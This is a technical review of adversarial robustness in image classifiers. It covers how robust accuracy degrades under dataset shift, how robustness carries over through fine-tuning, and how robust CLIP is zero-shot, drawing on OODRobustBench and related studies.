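Every network needs 80 evaluations under attack, one on the original test set and 79 on shifted images. AutoAttack would take too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the public RobustBench models, the two attacks gave robust accuracies that generally differed by less than half a percentage point. For the two exceptions, they used a stronger version of the attack. The comparison covered only in-distribution images, so if MM5 misses more adversarial examples on shifted images, the true losses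 in robust accuracy are somewhat larger than reported.

### How much robust accuracy the shifts remove

Robust accuracy falls by an average of 18 points across the dataset shifts for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet networks. Li and colleagues also give combined figures of 18, 31 and 24 points for the same three groups. These don't measure the effect of dataset shift alone, because they average in tests on unshifted images with attacks unlike those used in training. The combined figure for the ℓ2 networks is much higher because they lose 42 points under these unforeseen attacks.

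The losses also differ widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks lose an average of 38 points on the renditions in CIFAR10-R, 32 under reduced contrast and 30 in fog, but only 9 under Gaussian noise. This fits the frequency explanation, because adversarially trained networks depend on the low frequencies that fog and low contrast alter.

Some of the loss in robust accuracy comes from mistakes on unattacked images, and some from attacks succeeding more often. The table shows the two effects separately for three networks, again using the share of attacks withstood (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy). The first is the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the published ranking, a large network trained partly on images from a diffusion model. Swin-L is the most robust of the ImageNet networks. Each cell gives the values before and after the shift.

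| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% → 58% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 62% → 48% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% → 51% |

If the best CIFAR-10 network had still withstood 76% of attacks after the shift, its robust accuracy would have fallen to about 58%. Lower clean accuracy explains about half of its 26-point loss, and greater vulnerability explains the rest. For Swin-L, lower clean accuracy explains roughly two thirds of the loss. On PACS, greater vulnerability explains a smaller share of the loss, but the attack budget was only 2/255.

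### The straight line

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, the fitted lines are

$$\text{robust accuracy on natural shifts}=0.64\,x-6.30,$$
$$\text{robust accuracy under corruptions}=0.79\,x-4.16,$$

where $x$ is robust accuracy on the ordinary test set and all figures are percentages. The lines explain 99% and 98% of the variation between networks. For the best network, $x$ is 70.7, so the predictions are 38.9% on natural shifts and 51.7% under corruptions. Their average is 45.3%, less than a point above the measured 44.4%. The main results table in the paper lists 20 of these networks, and all but one are within 1.5 points of the prediction.

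Recht and colleagues found a linear trend in clean accuracy for ImageNetV2. The OODRobustBench project page notes that robust accuracy need not follow such a trend, because it usually trades off with clean accuracy. RobustBench had already reported a linear trend in robustness, but from only 39 networks and three shifts.

Clean accuracy is also a poor substitute for robust accuracy when predicting robustness after a shift, so anyone making the prediction has to attack the network on the original data first. Among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, clean accuracy on the ordinary test set explains only 12% of the variation in robust accuracy on shifted images. On ImageNet it explains 75%, perhaps because those networks differ more in overall quality, which affects both kinds of accuracy.

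The trend also does not extend to every unforeseen attack. Robust accuracy at 8/255 predicts robust accuracy at 12/255 almost perfectly, but it explains only 10% of the variation in robust accuracy under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It explains 2% under LPA, which limits changes by a measure of perceived similarity.

The slope of each line shows how much robust accuracy on the shifted images rises as robust accuracy on the ordinary test set rises. The last column gives the robust accuracy on the shifted images that the line predicts for a network with 100% robust accuracy on the ordinary test set.

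| Shift | Slope | Variation explained | Prediction at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 0.98 | 99% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | 99% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 86% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.49 | 97% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 0.39 | 92% | 34% |
| CIFAR10-R | 0.25 | 93% | 20% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.82 | 99% | 78% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 95% | 49% |
| ObjectNet | 0.30 | 90% | 24% |
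| ImageNet, fog | 0.12 | 83% | 8% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 65% | 2% |

Almost all of a gain in robustness carries over to images with altered brightness, even though a moderate change in brightness can alter an image by well over the attack budget. In fog, much less carries over: a 10-point gain in robustness on ordinary ImageNet images becomes a gain of about one point.

The relationship is linear, so within the range of existing networks, each extra point of robust accuracy before the shift brings the same gain after it, about 0.71 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks. Li and colleagues describe this pattern as diminishing returns because more robust networks lose more points under shift, but those networks also keep a slightly larger share of their robust accuracy. The weakest network in the main results table falls from 43.3% to 25.3%, keeping 58%, while the best one keeps 63%.

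Adversarial training also seems to make clean accuracy under corruption easier to predict. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the usual test set explains about 80% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among adversarially trained networks, but almost none among ordinary ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise lowering the accuracy of ordinary networks by large amounts that vary a lot between them. They took the figures for ordinary networks from an earlier study that used different models and transformed the accuracies before fitting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

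### Is there a ceiling?

Extending the average lines to $x=100$ gives robust accuracies under shift of 66% for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, 71% for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 networks and 43% for ImageNet networks. Li and colleagues treat these figures as approximate upper limits for existing methods. They conclude that further progress on ordinary benchmarks is unlikely to make networks reliably robust on new data.

They acknowledge that this assumes the trend continues. The best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network has a robust accuracy of 71% and the best ImageNet network 60%, so they extend the lines 29 and 40 points past the highest observation, to 100%.

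The ceiling also depends on fitting the lines to raw percentages. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs after a logit transformation. On that scale, a rising line always reaches 100% on shifted data when accuracy on ordinary data reaches 100%, so a ceiling below 100% cannot occur. Drawing a line on each scale through the same two CIFAR-10 networks, TRADES and the best one, shows how much the scale matters.

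| Robust accuracy on ordinary images | Prediction under shift, raw line | Prediction under shift, logit line |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36.8% | 36.4% |
| 80% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| 90% | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 91.6% |

The lines differ by only about half a point between the two networks but by 27 points at 99%, so a good fit between the networks isn't enough to choose which line to extend. The logit line may also be wrong, since a network could be perfect on photographs and still fail to recognise embroidery. The data support a prediction of slightly over 50% for a network that reaches 80%, but not a particular limit at 100%.

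The choice of test sets also affects the ceiling. ImageNet-A contributes an eighth of the ImageNet score, and adversarially trained networks have almost no robust accuracy on it. Its images were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so they are not typical of new photographs. Leaving ImageNet-A out and averaging the other three natural shifts raises the ImageNet ceiling from 43% to about 49%.

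Another problem with reading the line as a limit is that it describes how existing networks differ from one another. A method that achieved 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images would have to work very differently from any of them. We can't tell from the line whether such a method would learn features that also survive a shift, or fit the training distribution more closely so that its robustness carried over less well.

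### Where the line fails

The fit under noise gets much worse when the analysis includes only strong networks. Li and colleagues repeated the regressions for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks after removing those with the lowest sum of clean and robust accuracy. The table compares the whole collection with the networks whose sum is at least 140 points.

| Shift | Variation explained, all networks | Variation explained, strongest networks |
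|---|---|---|
| Average over all shifts | 99% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Fog | 97% | 68% |
| Contrast | 92% | 35% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 32% |
| Impulse noise | 81% | 20% |

Some decline is inevitable, because any correlation weakens when the range of accuracies narrows, but the fit on CIFAR-10.1 hardly changes. Li and colleagues suggest that the published networks, which make up most of the strong ones, vary more in training method than the weaker networks Li's team trained, which vary mainly in architecture. A designer choosing between two strong networks can therefore trust the line for a new set of similar photographs, but would need to test robustness to noise or low contrast directly.

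The largest exception is a network trained with HAT, a method intended to reduce the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. Its robust accuracy falls by 46 points under Gaussian noise (the average loss is 9), 43 under impulse noise (average 12) and 38 under shot noise (average 8). Its robust accuracy is 60.9% on ordinary images but about 15% under Gaussian noise, where the line predicts 46%.

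The HAT network's overall score is only about three points below the prediction, because the three kinds of noise make up just a tenth of that score. Its clean accuracy does not reveal its weakness to noise. Another network with the same architecture, trained with a method called AWP, performs almost identically on ordinary images, with a clean accuracy of 88.2% and a robust accuracy of 60.1%. Under shift, the two networks' clean accuracies are within half a point of each other, at 69.4% for HAT and 69.8% for AWP. The gap would probably be wider if noise had severely reduced HAT's clean accuracy. Noise seems to have made the HAT network much easier to attack without making it much worse at recognising the images.

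Li and colleagues found this collapse in only one of the four HAT networks on RobustBench, a WideResNet trained with extra synthetic images. The other three, including a smaller network also trained with synthetic images, did not collapse, so HAT in general does not seem to be the cause.

Milder versions of the problem appear in networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two methods that apply varied transformations to the training images, but not in those trained with the other augmentations in the study. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is an image operation that only these two methods use. They also saw unusually large losses under Gaussian and shot noise in a family of transformers trained with one recipe, but that recipe combines too many techniques for them to identify the cause.

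### Methods that beat the line

Li and colleagues highlight four training methods for their effective robustness, but only one is clearly more robust on shifted images than the fitted line predicts. The other three clearly exceed the prediction only under unforeseen attacks.

- Variation regularization penalises a network when its internal features vary a lot across the changes that an attacker could make to an image.
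- Hypersphere embedding (HE) scales the features and the final layer's weights to a fixed length, so that only their directions affect the classification.
- Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, instead of using one budget for all images.
- Adaptive smoothing (AS) combines the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

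Each row of the table compares a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD to one that uses the named method. The last two columns give the distance from the line in points.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under shift | Distance from line, shifted images | Distance from line, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation regularization | 86.5% → 72.7% | 52.4% → 49.9% | 31.6% → 31.8% | −0.6 → +1.5 | −2.8 → +6.6 |
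| HE | 85.3% → 85.1% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 32.1% → 32.4% | −0.9 → −0.7 | −1.9 → +16.2 |
| MMA | 80.4% → 84.4% | 39.0% → 41.9% | 22.2% → 24.7% | −0.4 → 0.0 | −1.3 → +10.7 |
| AS | 91.1% → 95.2% | 66.0% → 69.5% | 42.6% → 43.3% | +0.7 → −1.0 | −1.7 → +9.4 |

Even variation regularization gains less than half a point of robust accuracy on shifted images. It is above the line mainly because its robust accuracy on ordinary images is lower. It also lowers clean accuracy by almost 14 points. It only marginally meets Taori and colleagues' standard of positive effective and relative robustness.

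HE, MMA and AS improve robust accuracy on shifted images only about as much as their robust accuracy on unshifted images predicts, or less. Their large gains are against attacks that were not used in training. When Li and colleagues include these attacks in the ranking, HE rises from 70th place to third, even though its robust accuracy on shifted images is unremarkable. A reader who sees only the combined ranking could easily mistake HE for a good defence on new kinds of images.

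The gains under unforeseen attacks may also be partly an artefact of weak attacks. MMA was one of the two exceptions in the comparison of MM5 with AutoAttack, which shows that its robustness can look better than it is when the attack is too weak. Testing these methods with several strong attacks of each unforeseen kind would show how much of the gain is real.

In the final version of their paper, published in 2024, Li and colleagues report that more training data, stronger augmentation, newer architectures and larger networks have limited or no benefit. Their 2023 preprint was more positive about extra data and newer architectures. The difference matters less than it seems, because both assessments concern the distance from the line. Extra data does make networks more robust on shifted images. For example, one large CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy on shifted images rises from 35.9% to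 42.8% when its training includes synthetic images. But its robust accuracy on ordinary images also rises, from 57.2% to 66.2%, and this explains nearly all of the improvement. Its distance from the line grows only from 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

Larger networks follow the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Increasing a WideResNet from 36 million to 415 million parameters raises robust accuracy under shift from 38.5% to 41.4%, while its distance from the line stays at about 0.4 points.

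Among ImageNet architectures, the transformer ViT-B is a partial exception. It is 1.5 points above the line, while ResNet-152 is 1.3 points below it. The two have similar robust accuracy on ordinary images (45.9% and 43.6%), but under shift ViT-B scores 18.0% and ResNet-152 only 14.1%. Swin-B lies almost exactly on the line but has the highest robust accuracy of the three under shift (21.5%), because it also has the highest on ordinary images (56.3%). For choosing between these networks, robust accuracy on ordinary images matters more than distance from the line.

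## Carrying robustness to a new dataset by fine-tuning

*OODRobustBench* tested networks on new images without further training. A designer who has labelled images from the new dataset can instead fine-tune a pretrained network on them. Two claims about adversarial pretraining are easy to confuse: that it makes the fine-tuned network more accurate on clean target images, and that the fine-tuned network still resists attacks. Experiments support both under certain conditions, but often for different networks, because unrestricted training on clean target images tends to give the highest clean accuracy and can remove the network's robustness.

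### Clean accuracy on the target dataset

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, pretrained ResNets on ImageNet with various ℓ2 attack budgets and transferred them to 12 smaller datasets, using no attacks in fine-tuning or testing. In one version they trained only a new last layer and froze the rest of the network, and in the other they retrained all the weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on eight of the datasets, first for the best ordinary network and then for the best adversarially pretrained one.

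| Target dataset | New last layer only | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 → 81.2 | 86.2 → 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 → 95.5 | 97.7 → 98.7 |
| Cars | 44.5 → 51.4 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 → 44.2 | 86.2 → 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 → 69.3 | 88.6 → 89.1 |
| Scenes | 56.0 → 58.8 | 63.9 → 65.0 |
| Textures | 70.3 → 70.4 | 76.1 → 77.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5 → 73.6 | 86.6 → 87.3 |

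Training only a new last layer gives an average gain of about five points, but more than half of that comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning all the weights gives an average gain of less than one point.

These gains occur even though adversarial pretraining lowers ImageNet accuracy. For one architecture, pretraining with a budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks trained with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still did better on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each help separately.

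The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other datasets. Image resolution may explain the difference. Enlarging a CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block of about 49, so the differences between classes become large compared with the budget. The details that separate two kinds of aircraft are finer, so a network trained to ignore small changes may ignore them too. When Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the datasets behaved much more alike.

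In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on six datasets, varying the number of target images. The network adversarially pretrained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 outperformed the ordinary one on all six. Its advantage was largest when target images were scarce, and on handwritten Japanese characters and photographs of house numbers, which look least like ImageNet. The researchers attribute this advantage to a greater reliance on shape. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the adversarially trained network scored 20.1% before fine-tuning, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary one. After fine-tuning, the scores were 64.2% and 36.1%.

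Adversarial pretraining can also lower clean accuracy on the target. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained a new last layer on a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255. The network scored 88.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Utrera and colleagues, whose network did better than the ordinary one, point out that they used an ℓ2 budget. The size of the budget may matter more than the norm, since changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 5/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 7.6, more than twice the budget Utrera and colleagues used.

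The ordinary networks also differ between the studies. Shafahi and colleagues' network scored nine points higher on CIFAR-10 than Salman and colleagues' best one, although both groups trained only the last layer. Part of the 14-point gain in the table may therefore depend on how they trained that layer.

### How attacks could improve the features

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, analysed a linear model of this process. There are $T$ source tasks, each with two classes and at least $n$ examples. An input in task $t$ is

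$$x=y\,\mu_t+\text{noise},\qquad \mu_t=Ba_t,\qquad y=\pm1.$$

All tasks, including the target, share the matrix $B$, so every signal $\mu_t$ lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace, where $r$ is much smaller than the input dimension $p$. The learner fits a direction $\beta_t$ for each source task, estimates the subspace from these directions, and then fits the target classifier inside it. The excess error on the target is at most the error in the estimated subspace plus an error due to limited target data.

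Adversarial training affects only the estimate of the subspace. Write $\hat\mu_t$ for the average of $y\,x$ over the examples of task $t$. With the loss that Deng and colleagues use, training under attack amounts to solving

$$\max_{\|\beta\|_2\le1}\;\langle\beta,\hat\mu_t\rangle-\epsilon\|\beta\|_q,$$

where $q=2$ for an ℓ2 attack and $q=1$ for an ℓ∞ attack.

With an ℓ2 attack, the best $\beta$ is zero whenever $\hat\mu_t$ is shorter than $\epsilon$, and otherwise has the same direction as without an attack. A well-chosen $\epsilon$ therefore removes the tasks with weak signals, whose estimated directions are noisiest, and keeps those with clear signals.

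An ℓ∞ attack acts on each coordinate of $\hat\mu_t$ separately, setting it to zero if its magnitude is below $\epsilon$ and otherwise shrinking it toward zero by $\epsilon$. If $\hat\mu_t$ is (0.50, 0.30, 0.02, −0.03) and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, then $\beta$ points along (0.45, 0.25, 0, 0). When only about $s$ of the $p$ coordinates carry any signal, the part of the error that grows with dimension changes from order $r\sqrt{p/(nT)}$ to order $r\sqrt{s^2/(nT)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is an improvement if $s^2$ is much smaller than $p$.

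Deng and colleagues prove that if all tasks are equally clear and the signals are not sparse, no method can do much better than ordinary training.

They also pretrained networks on a tenth of ImageNet and trained a new last layer. Pretraining with an ℓ2 budget of 1 raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. The gains remained when they added the rest of ImageNet with labels guessed by another network. These results confirm the benefit but don't test the explanation, because they don't show which signals the pretraining discarded. In the model, the target also needs only the shared features. The same thresholding could hurt accuracy on a target that depends on faint details, which would fit the finding that small budgets worked best for aircraft and flowers.

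### Why unseen domains give a different answer

In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on unseen domains, but those networks had to classify the new images with a last layer learned on the original training domains. Fine-tuning trains the last layer on labelled target images, so it can reweight the features by how well they predict the target classes. The test images also come from the same source as the fine-tuning images, so there is little or no shift between the two.

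A network can therefore have features that are useful for training a new classifier and still be a worse classifier itself. It can also have higher average accuracy on the target dataset and still rely on backgrounds. When Moayeri and colleagues trained new last layers on Waterbirds, the adversarially pretrained networks usually lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinarily pretrained ones did.

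### Robustness with a new last layer

Shafahi and colleagues also measured robust accuracy, using a 20-step PGD attack. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network had 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.1% and 0% when the source network was trained without attacks. Some robustness therefore carries over even when the new layer is trained only on clean images.

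The robustness that carries over is modest. A network adversarially trained directly on CIFAR-10 has 45.8% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network withstood attacks on 38% of the images it classified correctly. With its new last layer, it withstood attacks on 25% of them on CIFAR-10, although ten classes should be easier to tell apart than a hundred. Shafahi and colleagues note that an ImageNet network attacked at 5/255 kept most of its robust accuracy, with 22.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with 27% on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 is the easier dataset, and the share of correctly classified images on which the network withstood attacks fell from about 46% to 26%.

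More robustness carries over when the datasets are similar. A network trained on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 and then given a new last layer had a robust accuracy of 25.2% on the same classes and 15.9% on the other half.

### A bound from the features

A new last layer inherits robustness because it receives only the features that the frozen network computes. If an attack barely moves the features, it barely moves the scores. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, made this precise. Write the network as $f(x)=Wg(x)$, where $g$ computes the features and row $W_j$ of the last layer turns them into the score for class $j$. If the network assigns $x$ to class $y$, no attack within the budget changes its answer as long as

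$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2<\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

for every allowed $\delta$. The proof takes one step. The attack changes the gap between the two scores by $\langle W_y-W_j,\;g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rangle$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the product of the two lengths. If the scores differ by 3 and the rows by 2, an attacker must move the features by at least 1.5.

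Averaging the largest movement over $n$ images gives what Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score:

$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2.$$

For the usual cross-entropy loss, the average rise in loss under attack on those images is at most $2\max_i\|W_i\|_2\cdot\mathrm{AS}$. Smaller weights in the last layer therefore lower this limit. In one experiment, penalising large weights reduced the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46.

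The bound is loose. In that experiment, which moved a network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the bound allowed a rise of 8.6 before the weight penalty. Only 13% of the test images met the condition for single images, while robust accuracy was 42%. The condition is also hard to verify, because Nern and colleagues search for the largest movement with an attack, which can miss it.

The score is more useful as a warning, since it needs no labels and a designer can compute it before training a new last layer. For one adversarially trained ImageNet network, the score was 1.3 on ImageNet, 2.8 on Intel Image (landscapes and street scenes), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (tiny grey pictures of clothes). With new last layers, the network had clean accuracy of at least 87% on all three new datasets, but its robust accuracy was 85% on Intel Image, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST.

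### Retraining more of the network on clean images

Shafahi and colleagues divided an adversarially trained network into 17 blocks to find where its robustness is located. They reset the last few blocks and retrained them on clean images from the same dataset. Retraining the last block or two did not reduce robustness, but it dropped suddenly when they retrained more. The loss on clean images does not penalise features that an attacker can easily change, so nothing in the training preserves the robust features.

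They then added a penalty that keeps the features close to the original ones. With $z_0$ for the features of the source network and $z$ for those of the fine-tuned network, training minimises

$$\text{loss on clean images}+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2.$$

The table shows the effect of $\lambda$ when they moved the CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10.

| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
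| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen features | 72.1% | 17.7% |

The network loses its robustness when the penalty is close to zero. With a penalty of 0.005, it is as robust as it is with frozen features and seven points more accurate on clean images, so freezing the features is stricter than necessary.

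Nern and colleagues show that retraining all of a model's weights does not always destroy robustness. They compared training only a new last layer, retraining all weights at once, and training the last layer before the rest. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Source and target | New last layer | All weights | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% | 93.9%, 1.4% |
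| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40.0% | 95.0%, 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5%, 56.8% | 90.1%, 7.5% | 89.2%, 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% | 98.5%, 44.5% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% | 95.7%, 63.5% | 95.6%, 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% | 93.9%, 85.9% |

Retraining all the weights reduces the CIFAR-100 network's robustness on every target. It doesn't reduce the ImageNet network's robustness on any target, and it greatly increases it on the two datasets of tiny images. The sensitivity scores suggest that fine-tuning on clean images damages features that already resist attacks on the target and improves features that don't. The CIFAR-100 network's features were already stable on CIFAR-10, and retraining raised their sensitivity score from 1.0 to 8.9. The ImageNet network's features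 were very unstable on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images, and retraining lowered their score from 53.2 to 9.0.

But the score alone doesn't determine robust accuracy. After retraining on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet network with the combined method has a score of 9.8 and a robust accuracy of 44.5%, while the other network has a similar score, 8.9, but a robust accuracy of 3.9%. This is consistent with the bound, which also depends on the last layer and the gaps between class scores.

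*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked robustness during training in 231 models with seven fine-tuning methods. A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy appeared consistently and early in fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning under attack

Fine-tuning can also be done on attacked images from the target dataset. Shafahi and colleagues started from an adversarially trained ImageNet network and compared this method with freezing the network and training only a new last layer on clean images. With very few images per class, the frozen network was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. With more images, fine-tuning under attack gave higher accuracy on attacked images but lower accuracy on clean ones, and took three times as long. Adversarial training from scratch on the target dataset was less accurate than fine-tuning under attack on both clean and attacked images.

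*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the largest comparison of design choices. It covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, two losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of fine-tuning: all weights for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), all weights for 5 epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs. The six target datasets are small, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. Every model was fine-tuned against ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255.

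The study ranks the 1,440 resulting networks by accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack in three norms, and under corruptions. It classes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and the corruptions as "unseen" perturbations. It does not test natural shifts, so a high rank does not show that a network would resist attacks on photographs from a new source.

The best combination was ConvNeXt-B with ordinary pretraining on the wider ImageNet collection, followed by 50 epochs of TRADES on all weights. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five kinds of test. Fine-tuning for 5 epochs averaged about 41% at best, and training only a new last layer averaged 43% at best. On Caltech101 (everyday objects) and a satellite image dataset, the best combinations exceeded 80% in all five tests. The best medium-sized network, ConvNeXt-T, averaged 55%. CoaT-Tiny, a small network that mixes convolutions with a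 transformer's attention layers, averaged 53% with roughly a tenth of ConvNeXt-B's parameters.

Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places both when fine-tuning lasted 5 epochs and when it changed only the last layer. With 50 epochs on all weights, the best of them came ninth. Robustness from pretraining is therefore most valuable when fine-tuning is short or limited to the last layer. However, the adversarially pretrained networks had all trained on the standard ImageNet with a thousand classes, while the winner of the 50-epoch comparison had used the larger collection. Some of its lead may come from the extra data.

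The guide also recommends switching to a different loss for fine-tuning, because five of the six best networks with adversarial pretraining were fine-tuned that way. But all of them were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which was the better loss overall. The advantage may therefore come from TRADES rather than from switching. Also, with only six datasets, a result at least this lopsided in favour of switching would occur about 11% of the time if both choices were equally good.

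*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) helps explain why the length of fine-tuning matters so much. It found that when a network with ordinary pretraining is fine-tuned on adversarial examples from the start, it begins to learn the new task only in later epochs, and sometimes ends up barely better than guessing. After 5 epochs, such a network may not have started to adapt, whereas an adversarially pretrained one has less to change. The paper proposes varying the attack budget during fine-tuning to reduce the delay.

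Adversarial fine-tuning may also be getting faster. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) replaced PGD with a one-step attack, which cut training time to a quarter. Average robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. One-step training from scratch can fail completely at large budgets, but starting from a pretrained model seems to make that much less likely, especially if only the last layer is trained.

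Attackers who have only a public network can use it to craft input changes that also mislead models privately fine-tuned from it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence against such attacks that tunes the public network once, aiming to keep it robust on many target tasks without losing clean accuracy.

A developer might avoid retraining by adversarially pretraining a model once and letting users adapt it through examples in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies this in theory. The model is given labelled examples of a new task and classifies a new input while its weights stay fixed. When each class is a Gaussian cloud, adversarial pretraining produces the best possible robust classifier of this kind. The result covers simplified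 transformers without the usual nonlinear steps, and the new tasks come from the same family as the pretraining tasks, a much milder change than moving from ImageNet to satellite pictures.

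## Robustness of large pretrained models on datasets they were not tuned on

CLIP can classify images from a new dataset without labelled examples, using only the names of the classes, so researchers can tune it against attacks on one dataset and measure its robust accuracy on a dozen others without further training. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robust accuracy on any of them. Adversarial tuning on ImageNet gives it considerable robustness on the other datasets but lowers its average clean accuracy on them by 6 to 19 points. Adversarial pretraining on about a billion web images avoids that loss on average, though not on satellite images.

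### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn their inputs into embeddings (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and its caption's embedding, and lowers the similarity between the image's embedding and those of the other captions in the batch.

With $t_k$ for the user's description of class $k$, such as "A photo of a dog", CLIP assigns an image $x$ to the class

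$$\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

The text embeddings serve as the weights of a classifier's last layer, so changing the list of class names changes the classifier. An attacker who alters only the image can still use PGD or AutoAttack, because the similarities between the image and text embeddings are ordinary class scores.

### Natural shifts, corruptions and attacks

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ImageNet-trained networks of the same architecture, using seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and the natural shifts. The last two rows are sets of video frames.

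| Test set | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| YouTube-BB | 50.1 | 56.7 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
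| ImageNet-Vid | 60.1 | 64.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 |

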